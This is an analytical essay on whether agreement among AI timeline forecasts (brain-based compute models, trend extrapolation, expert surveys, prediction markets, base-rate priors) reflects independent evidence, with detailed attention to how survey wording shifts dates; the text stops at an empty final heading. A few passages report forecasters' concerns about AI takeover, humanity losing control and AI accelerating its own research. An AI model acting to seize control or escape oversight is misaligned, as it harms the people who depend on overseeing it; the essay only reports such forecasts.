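# Agreement among AI timeline forecasts: independent evidence or shared error?

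## The forecasting methods and what each predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or have some stated effect on the world. Most forecasters have in mind roughly human ability across most kinds of mental work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People make these forecasts in five main ways. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs and when AI developers could afford that much; they extend measured trends in what AI systems can do; they survey experts; they pool guesses on forecasting platforms and prediction markets; or they reason from base rates, using how long people have tried to build AGI without success. Commentators often say that the resulting dates agree and treat the agreement as a reason to believe them. How strongly the agreement supports the dates depends first on what each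 method forecasts.

Properly stated, a timeline is a probability distribution: for every future year, it gives the probability that the event has happened by then. Most people who quote one quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasts can share a median and differ about almost everything else. In a 2023 review of ten timelines, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, listed a median of 2039 for the forecasting platform Metaculus and 2040 for the researcher Ajeya Cotra. But the Metaculus forecasters did not reach 90% until 2193, while Cotra reached it in 2077. (Epoch AI interpolated some of its dates from fitted curves, so the far ends are rough.)

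A group's median leaves out even more, because it shows neither each expert's uncertainty nor the disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on LEAP, a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions about AI. About half of the variation in the panel's answers came from individual experts' uncertainty and about half from disagreement among them. A median can also be conditional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by then moves the year of even odds to roughly 2057, interpolating linearly between the panel's 50% and 75% dates.

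### What would count as arrival

Four terms cover most of the events that forecasters date. The broadest is transformative AI (TAI), which Karnofsky (2016) introduced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, later published a note stressing that this is a far more extreme change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology". In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra described TAI as AI capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold, a figure based on the rise in growth from about 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to about 1% after it.

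AGI has no settled definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and list several rival meanings. LEAP's stricter definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

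The other two terms come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents dated FAOL about seventy years later than HLMI, although the two events sound nearly identical. The definition of HLMI also varies between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, requires machines to do "every or almost every task", a slightly lower bar.

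Some of these terms describe different stages rather than different levels of ability. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. People then build it into widely used products and workflows, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long, as when American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay for AI may not be as long. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

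HLMI and FAOL belong to the first stage, since Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's wording excludes that requirement. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, so it falls somewhere between the first and second stages. TAI belongs to the third stage.

### Five ways of arriving at a date

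**Biological anchors.** Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain to estimate how much computation it takes to produce general intelligence, and then estimated when a developer could afford to use that much to train one model. She considered six estimates of the amount. The smallest is what one brain computes between birth and the age of 32, about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations once adjusted; the largest is what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹. Three in between assume a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power, and differ in how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The sixth bases the number of adjustable parameters on the size of the human genome. Cotra weighted the estimates by her own judgment: 65% on the three neural-network versions combined,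 10% each on evolution and the genome, 5% on the single lifetime, and 10% on the possibility that all six are too low, in which case she assumed no TAI this century. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* lays out the other half of the model, which projects three trends: better algorithms, cheaper computation and larger budgets. The model's output is the year in which a big enough training run becomes affordable, with a median of 2052. Strictly, that is a date for an input to TAI, and Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, recommends using the model to set limits on the date of TAI. Cotra thought the model gave too high a probability to early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low a probability to late ones, because researchers would by then have found other routes.

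**Trend extrapolation.** This method extends a series of measurements into the future, such as the computation that goes into leading models or their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The series that timeline forecasters now cite most is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, sets AI agents the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the agents succeed half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster in the most recent data. The slower trend puts week-long projects within agents' reach by the late 2020s, and the faster one as early as late 2026 or early 2027. This method leaves less room for opinion than forecasts based on the brain, but forecasters still have to choose the series, the stretch of it to extend, and the level that counts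 as reaching the milestone. A month-long horizon describes performance on a set of tasks, mostly in software, so a forecaster who equates it with AGI is making a further claim. Some forecasters don't make that claim. The AI 2027 project, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, forecast a "superhuman coder" and gave it roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice charity.

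**Expert surveys.** These rely on people who know the technology. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, with 352 replies from 1,634 authors; the 2023 round drew 2,778. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published 50% date for HLMI, 2047, comes from the average of 1,714 people's curves and need not match any one respondent's view. A different 774 people answered the question about FAOL. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. LEAP surveys the same panel every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters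 Think About the Future of AI Research* lists AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers among its members. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. They forecast when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it also makes each answer partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

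**Platforms and markets.** On Metaculus, anyone can volunteer a forecast, and the site combines them into one distribution. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold's traders have mostly used play money, while Kalshi's use dollars. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. As a group, forecasters on platforms and markets have done well on short-range political and economic questions, but that may be little evidence of how well they predict AGI. They forecast whatever the written rules specify. Metaculus defines its main AGI question by four conditions, and in February 2026 its forecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would meet them by 2033. 80,000 Hours thinks the conditions are too strict because they include general robotic abilities, but also too lax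 because a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. Sarma and colleagues argue that any platform has to narrow "AGI" to something checkable, and that narrower targets tend to be easier to reach, which makes these dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Markets also have the problem that a trader who is right about 2045 has money tied up until then.

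**Outside-view priors.** Outside-view forecasts ignore the details of the technology and look at how efforts of the same general kind have gone. The best-known example is Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, from 2021, which start from only the knowledge that researchers began trying to build AI in 1956 and have not yet succeeded. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures, at 1/(n + 2), or about 1.5% for the year after 64 failed years. The same rule implies an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year, so Davidson generalised it and based the starting odds on comparable cases. He also had to decide when the attempts began and what counts as an attempt, such as a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work. Epoch AI reads the result as an 11% chance of TAI or AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Two other outside-view models in Epoch AI's review also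 have medians after 2100. One counts the major insights that AI still needs and assumes they arrive at a steady rate. The other estimates when the next great shift in how economies grow will happen, so using it to forecast AI requires assuming that AI will cause that shift.

### Models and judgments

Epoch AI sorted its ten timelines into two kinds. A model-based forecast uses an explicit model to calculate the date from estimates of the quantities it depends on. Examples include biological anchors, Davidson's priors, and trend extrapolations whose author has fixed an endpoint. A judgment-based forecast is a date that a person or group gives after weighing everything they know, without using a formal model to produce the final number. Examples include surveys, Metaculus and the published views of individuals. Epoch AI likens model-based forecasts to a prior, the belief one starts from, and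 judgment-based forecasts to a posterior, the belief one holds after taking in the rest of the evidence.

If that comparison is right, the two kinds of forecast are not independent evidence, because the people who make judgments may already have used the models. Several cases in Epoch AI's list seem to fit this pattern. Cotra appears twice, once for the biological anchors model and once for a personal forecast of 2040, which she reached by updating that model and lowering the bar for TAI. Karnofsky's forecast of 2060 drew on several of the models in the list. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, moved its dates earlier largely because its members had shifted from outside-view models towards inside-view ones, which use details such as computing power and algorithms.

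When Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, the combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments, so the judges were not simply copying the models. They were either using information that none of the models contained or giving the outside-view models very little weight. Epoch AI suspected that recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs explained much of the gap, in which case many of the judges were relying on the same evidence.

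Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, markets and models of computing power as independent approaches, and infer that their common movement towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. That inference holds only if the methods really are independent. Similar dates could come from separate assessments or from one assessment that the other methods reuse.

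## How closely the forecasts agree

AI timeline forecasts based on people's judgment agree more closely than those from formal models. In Epoch AI's 2023 review, the medians of the five judgment-based forecasts all fell between 2039 and 2060, while those of the five models ranged from 2052 to after 3000.

| Kind | Forecast | 10% by | 50% by | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
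| Model | Biological anchors | 2031 | 2052 | 47% | 78% |
| Model | Whole brain emulation | 2047 | 2064 | 25% | 88% |
| Model | Semi-informative priors | 2044 | after 2100 | 11% | 20% |
| Model | Economic phase transitions | 2042 | after 2100 | 8% | 21% |
| Model | Insights still needed | 2060 | after 3000 | 8% | 15% |
| Judgment | Metaculus, October 2022 | 2025 | 2039 | 63% | 83% |
| Judgment | Ajeya Cotra | 2026 | 2040 | 60% | 97% |
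| Judgment | Samotsvety | 2024 | 2043 | 60% | 89% |
| Judgment | AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2029 | 2059 | 40% | 74% |
| Judgment | Holden Karnofsky | 2024 | 2060 | 44% | 67% |

The two earliest model medians are only twelve years apart, but they are for different events. The brain-emulation model estimates when researchers could copy a whole human brain into software. That requires enough computing power, a project rich enough to pay for it, a sufficiently detailed brain scan, and enough neuroscience to make the copy run. The model draws a date for each requirement from a distribution that its author set partly by judgment, then takes the latest of the four. Since TAI doesn't require emulation, Epoch AI suggests reading the result as roughly the latest date for TAI if machine learning stalls.

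The other three models give AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, compared with 47% for biological anchors. The models' combined median of 2089 means little because it falls in the gap between the two early medians and the three late ones. Epoch AI warns that the combined figure depends heavily on the weights its staff chose, and even more on the averaging formula.

The judgments are closer together, but 2039 to 2060 is still a wide range, between 16 and 37 years away as of 2023. The forecasters were also predicting at least four different events. The survey's 738 respondents predicted when HLMI would arrive, and 314 Metaculus forecasters predicted when a system would meet that site's written conditions. Eight members of Samotsvety predicted when a machine could pass a Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, while Cotra and Karnofsky predicted when TAI would arrive.

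Some of the figures in the review are unreliable, especially for early dates. Karnofsky had said there was "more than a 10% chance" of TAI by 2036. Epoch AI ignored that figure and fitted a curve to his later dates, which gives a 24% chance by 2030, a much bolder forecast. The phase-transitions row can't be right, since it gives a 10% chance by 2042 but only 8% by 2050.

### The dates in late 2026

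Most of the judgments have moved earlier since then, and a new group of very early forecasts appeared in November 2026. METR had just published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the report, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check much of the report.

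Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do every part of AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate all white-collar work. According to the post, as quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the contributors thought an SAR was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

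Other forecasters gave later dates during the year. *My AI Opinions*, a June post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The latest AI Impacts survey, published in September, has a median of 2042, and the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is later still.

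| Forecaster | When stated | Event | 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | November 2026 | SAR: does all parts of AI research | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI: can automate all white-collar work | Around 2028 (35–65% before then) |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI under four written conditions, including robotic abilities | 2033 |
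| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey | September 2026 | HLMI: every task done better and more cheaply than by human workers | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Mid-2026 | AGI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Mid-2026 | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

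These medians span 23 years, about as many as the judgments did in 2023. But the events are now expected much sooner, so the same span is a bigger disagreement relative to the wait. In 2023 the longest expected wait was a little over twice the shortest. By the end of 2026, LEAP's experts expected a wait more than three times as long as the Metaculus forecasters did, and including the AI Futures Project makes the ratio far larger.

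Differences in definition explain some of this. An SAR needs to be good at only one kind of work, so it could well arrive before AGI. But TED-AI and LEAP's AGI have nearly the same definition, since both must outperform excellent professionals across non-physical work. If anything, TED-AI's "top expert" is a higher bar than LEAP's 90th percentile. LEAP's median expert gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, after allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a similar chance of arriving 22 years earlier, before 2028.

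There are reasons to expect LEAP's date to be somewhat later. Its AGI has to be on sale for no more than a set price, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it exists. The panel also answered before METR published its report, and had to allow for a deliberate slowdown. It would be surprising if these differences explained a gap of two decades. Slow adoption can't explain the gap either. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that more than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, but LEAP's definition doesn't require wide adoption.

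Forecasters who follow the same evidence closely also disagree. After reading METR's report, thezvi put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at not far under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true under a more precise definition.

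The spread is harder to see in public discussion because people use "timelines" for many events besides the arrival of a given ability. thezvi lists several, including the point after which human decisions no longer matter, visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. Lifland said in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use phrases like this to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Two people who give the same date for "losing control" could therefore be predicting very different events.

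### Agreement on direction

Forecasters can disagree about the date and still agree that it is getting closer. Sarma and colleagues relied on this kind of agreement. Over several years, forecasts have moved to earlier dates. The AI Impacts median for HLMI went from about 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. Metaculus's main AGI median went from 2039 in October 2022 to 2033 in February 2026.

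Over shorter periods, it isn't true that every group has kept moving earlier. Metaculus also asks about "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, and the median on that question moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. (Whether those forecasters were reacting to published reports is a separate matter.)

The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model its forecasters had used in April. They attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how AI would automate AI research, so the later date was not mainly a response to disappointing AI progress.

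The group then reversed course. Its next milestone was the Automated Coder, which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reported only slightly shorter timelines, and the large change came in November. Someone who compared only April 2025 with November 2026 would think the group had expected very early dates throughout, and would miss that it had moved its dates several years later in between.

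Forecasts based only on base rates can move later simply because time passes. Suppose each calendar year since 1956 counts as one failed attempt. After n failures, the plain version of Laplace's rule gives even odds of success within the next n + 1 attempts. In 2020, after 64 failed years, the median was 65 years away, in 2085. In 2026, after 70, it is 71 years away, in 2097. Each year without success moves the median two years later, however much AI systems improved that year. Davidson's more careful versions need not do this, since some of them count research effort or computing power as the attempts, and those have grown quickly. Whether the same six years move a forecast later can therefore depend on what the forecaster counts as an attempt.

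Forecasters also disagree about what the newest data show. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is doing much worse on real research work than the benchmark trends imply. OpenAI has published data on the length of task that its systems complete at an 80% success rate in use inside the company. Naam writes that this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's measurements predicted. METR's November report and the data Naam cites could both be right, because faster progress on well-specified tests does not necessarily carry over to messy work. But forecasters who trust one source much more than the other will revise their timelines in different directions, depending on which one they trust.

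When forecasters all move their dates earlier, this may show that their old dates were wrong, but it doesn't show that the new ones are right. A good forecast already accounts for what the forecaster expects to learn, so revisions should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. In thezvi's view, people who changed their forecasts a lot after METR's report had made an earlier mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their internal progress for months. But Kokotajlo's revision was at least partly a response to a real surprise, since he had given only about a 4% chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did.

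### A weaker claim that most forecasters accept

Karnofsky's statement about 2036 suggests that forecasters who disagree about the median may still agree that there is more than a 10% chance of TAI or AGI within 15 years. Counting from 2023, all five judgments in Epoch AI's review reach 10% by 2038, but biological anchors is the only model that does. Within 25 years, the semi-informative priors and brain-emulation models also reach 10%, while the insights model still does not. The phase-transitions model's figures conflict, so it is unclear whether it does.

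As of late 2026, nearly all the forecasters in the second table easily accept the 15-year version, since most of them give even odds by 2042. LEAP's experts almost certainly accept it too. Their median forecast could be below 10% in 2041 only if it rose by about 30 percentage points in the following nine years. But the second table contains no outside-view model. On the 2023 figures, Davidson's priors reach 10% in 2044, which would still narrowly miss the 2041 cutoff.

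### Whether there is any agreement to explain

A sceptic can use all this to argue that the agreement is an illusion. Models that use different methods give dates decades or centuries apart, and forecasts seem to agree only when one leaves out the models and compares people's predictions. Some of the apparent agreement among people also comes from ignoring that they were forecasting different events. In the 2023 review, Metaculus's median for AGI and Cotra's for TAI were only a year apart. If TAI requires a more capable system than AGI, or years of use in the economy, then similar dates for the two events imply different views of how fast AI is advancing.

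The range also depends on which forecasts were selected. Epoch AI included only forecasts that their authors had explained in detail and that it could summarise as probabilities, and it names Kokotajlo's as one it left out. His dates have generally been early, so including them would probably have widened the range.

The sceptic can add that forecasters agree only on the weak claim, which commits them to very little. The plain version of Laplace's rule, using only the fact that 70 years of attempts at AI have failed, gives a 17% chance of success in the next 15 years. Davidson's priors give a lower chance because they start from lower odds. Many people could accept a claim that such a crude rule supports without having several independent lines of evidence for it.

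I think the sceptic is right about the dates, but people making decisions often don't need a date. If AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and preparing for it takes ten years or more, a 10% chance within 15 years is enough to justify starting to prepare. Someone deciding whether to train safety researchers, or to begin negotiating an international agreement, would probably make the same choice with a median of 2033 as with one of 2050. For that person, it matters much more that almost every judge in both tables accepts the weak claim than that they disagree about everything else.

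How useful this reply is depends on the decision. thezvi argues that a plan should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't. The weak claim supports this kind of hedging but gives much less support to measures with serious downsides that only make sense if the event is very close. The AI Futures Project's forecasters called a pause in frontier development "incredibly urgent" if an SAR is coming in 2027. Most of the other forecasters in the second table don't expect anything comparable that soon, and Mother Jones reports that even within the AI safety community, most people think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

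## How survey wording moves the dates

Question wording accounts for some of the agreement between forecasts and some of the disagreement. The AI Impacts surveys give the clearest evidence of this because they put different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of respondents. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

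AI Impacts has run the survey four times with nearly identical questions. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. They offered each person $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. Of those contacted, 15% replied. They assigned questions at random, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. This is why more than twice as many people gave dates for HLMI as for FAOL.

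The fourth round took place in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, so the HLMI median of 2042 reflects what researchers thought 21 months earlier. Other forecasters gave much earlier dates in late 2026, and news since the survey may explain some of the gap.

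### Every task or every occupation

In all four rounds, respondents dated FAOL more than fifty years later than HLMI, though someone who read both definitions would probably expect similar dates. The definitions are much alike, except that HLMI is about every task and FAOL is about every occupation. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do the surgeon's job. The FAOL wording is, if anything, easier to satisfy, because it counts machines that "could be built" even if nobody has built them yet.

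| Round | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% by | FAOL, 50% by | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last from Portfolio. Some summaries give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round.)

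Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. The two sets of questions differed in several ways besides the choice between tasks and occupations. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for wars or bans. The people asked about FAOL had also just estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about a job so hard to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. These differences all varied together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect.

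The HLMI definition covers every task, including a surgeon's decisions about which operations are worth doing and how to respond when something unexpected happens, so these parts of the job don't distinguish the two events. Respondents may still have seen a real difference if they thought that a machine could perform each step well but might fail at the whole job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap either, since both questions were about feasibility.

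The answers about single occupations make it less likely that the gap between the dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes mainly from a real difference between the two milestones. If FAOL were late only because it includes every last job, most individual jobs should have earlier dates than HLMI. In the chart of the 2023 results, surgeon and AI researcher both come after it. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but together their answers imply a period in which machines do every task better than people and still can't replace surgeons. This suggests that asking about jobs leads people to give later dates, even when the question covers only one job.

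Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third, indirect way. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extended that rate of progress in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for FAOL. This weakly supports the earlier date, because the typical respondent had spent only five years in the area and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before AI could do everything.

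### Naming a year or naming a probability

A second experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. This is the fixed-probabilities version. The other half, who had the fixed-years version, gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The other milestones used 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

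Someone with a settled view should give the same curve in both versions. But in 2023, the 875 people who named years reached even odds after 17 years, in 2040, while the 837 who named probabilities for fixed years reached them after 34 years, in 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

One plausible explanation is that people without a firm view give a moderate-sounding answer to whatever they are asked. Such a person might say 20 years when asked when HLMI will be as likely as not, but 25% when asked for the chance within 20 years, which puts even odds much later. Many respondents probably had no firm view, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Some also struggled with the format. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from about 200 people who gave a lower probability for a later date, which is logically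 impossible.

Answers were steadier on some other subjects. In 2023, four differently worded questions about human extinction or a similarly severe outcome all had medians of 5% or 10%. Those medians still differ by a factor of two, as do the two HLMI waits, but doubling a wait of decades moves the date by many years.

### Turning the answers into one date

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three answers. They then average everyone's curves, and the published median is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

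The choice of curve matters most when the date lies beyond the years people were thinking about. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 40. Those answers barely constrain when the chance will reach 50%. A Weibull curve through both points reaches it after about 245 years, and a log-logistic curve, another common choice for waiting times, after about 307.

This is a bigger problem for FAOL than for HLMI. The 2023 median for HLMI was 24 years away, within the 40 years that the fixed-years version covered. The median for FAOL was 93 years away, but the fixed-years version asked about 50 years at most, so the later part of the curve is extrapolated for the half of respondents who got that version. Less extrapolation is needed at the early end, where the two events are much closer together. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.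 The survey therefore measures the difference less precisely than the 69-year gap between the medians suggests, although even a ten-year gap is odd for two events defined so similarly.

Averaging the curves also gives extreme answers a lot of influence. Suppose five respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 70%, 60%, 55%, 5% and 0%. Their average is 38%, so the published median would fall after 2050. The middle answer is 55%, so an analyst who used the middle answer for each year would put the median before 2050. With different answers, the average could just as easily give the earlier date. Some respondents did answer "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. This keeps those respondents' curves near zero over any period of practical interest.

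Adamczewski's analysis uses the median answer and combines the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (FAOL). It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the published HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. Much of that difference probably comes from including the later FAOL answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using the median. In the same analysis, the middle half of the experts gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048, so any single date conveys little about their views.

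The published HLMI date also depends on how many people received each version of the question. AI Impacts asked half of them to name years and half to name probabilities, and the combined date from the 2023 survey was 2047. If everyone had received the same version, the same population of researchers would have produced a headline date of about 2040 or 2057, depending on the version.

### How much this matters for comparisons between methods

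These effects are large compared with the differences between forecasts. The judgment-based medians in Epoch AI's 2023 review spanned 21 years. Whether the survey asked for years or probabilities moved its HLMI date by 17 years, and whether it asked about tasks or occupations moved its date by 69 years.

Epoch AI's table used the HLMI question from the 2022 survey. If it had used FAOL instead, the survey's median would have been 2164, and the judgment-based forecasts would have spanned 125 years. Grace and colleagues similarly note that their HLMI dates resemble the other judgment-based forecasts, while their FAOL dates are later than all of them.

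The match with biological anchors also depends on the question. The 2023 HLMI date was five years before that model's median of 2052. The match is looser but still there when the respondents are split in half, with one half's date 12 years before the model's and the other's five years after it. But the FAOL date was 64 years after the model's. A writer could therefore quote the same survey accurately to show either that surveys and brain-based models agree, by citing HLMI, or that they disagree, by citing FAOL.

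A match within 15 years counts as much evidence only if there is a reason to prefer HLMI that doesn't depend on the date it gives. The best reason is that HLMI is closer to what other forecasters mean by AGI, but this is debatable because several definitions of AGI refer to jobs. LEAP's, for example, sets a standard for each occupation. Yet the LEAP experts' median of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving this century, is close to the HLMI dates and far from the FAOL ones, so mentioning occupations may not always add decades. But LEAP's definition is easier to meet in other ways (it leaves out physical work, for example), which should make its date earlier.

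Other forecasters may also be less sensitive to wording than the survey's respondents. Someone who has spent months building a model, or who regularly makes forecasts that are scored, has had more reason to check that their probabilities and dates are consistent. Grace and colleagues suggest that numerical training helps, and that AI researchers may therefore be less easily swayed than the college graduates in an experiment they cite. Those graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on whether they had seen example odds for other unlikely events. Even so, 17 years is a large effect for a group with numerical training, and if a forecast has been made under only one wording, we can't tell how far another would move it.

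### Whether the surveys still measure change

Defenders of the surveys can reply that biased questions still detect change if the bias stays the same, just as a clock set ten minutes fast can time a race. AI Impacts gives this as a reason for keeping its questions almost identical from round to round.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in December 2024. Even the 2023 respondents who received the fixed-years version expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 respondents did overall. A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain the shift. The 2023 round added authors from four more publication venues, but their HLMI dates differed from the original group's by only about three months.

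From 2016 to 2022, the direction of change depended on the question. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* shows a similar problem among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. The 22 who had the fixed-years version changed their HLMI forecasts by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.026), while the 27 who had the fixed-probabilities version showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). The second group was so small that a real change could easily have gone undetected, but a researcher's conclusion about whether opinion had moved would still have depended on which version they used.

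Wording also affects the size of a change, at least when it is measured in years. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date fell by 48 years and the HLMI date by only 13, but the remaining wait shrank by similar proportions, about 35% for FAOL and 37% for HLMI. In the last three rounds, the wait was roughly four times as long when the question asked about occupations. If that ratio is stable, either question can be used to track how fast expectations are changing, provided that one compares proportions. But the ratio was only 2.7 in 2016, so using it to convert one kind of date into the other would be risky.

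## When agreement between sources is evidence

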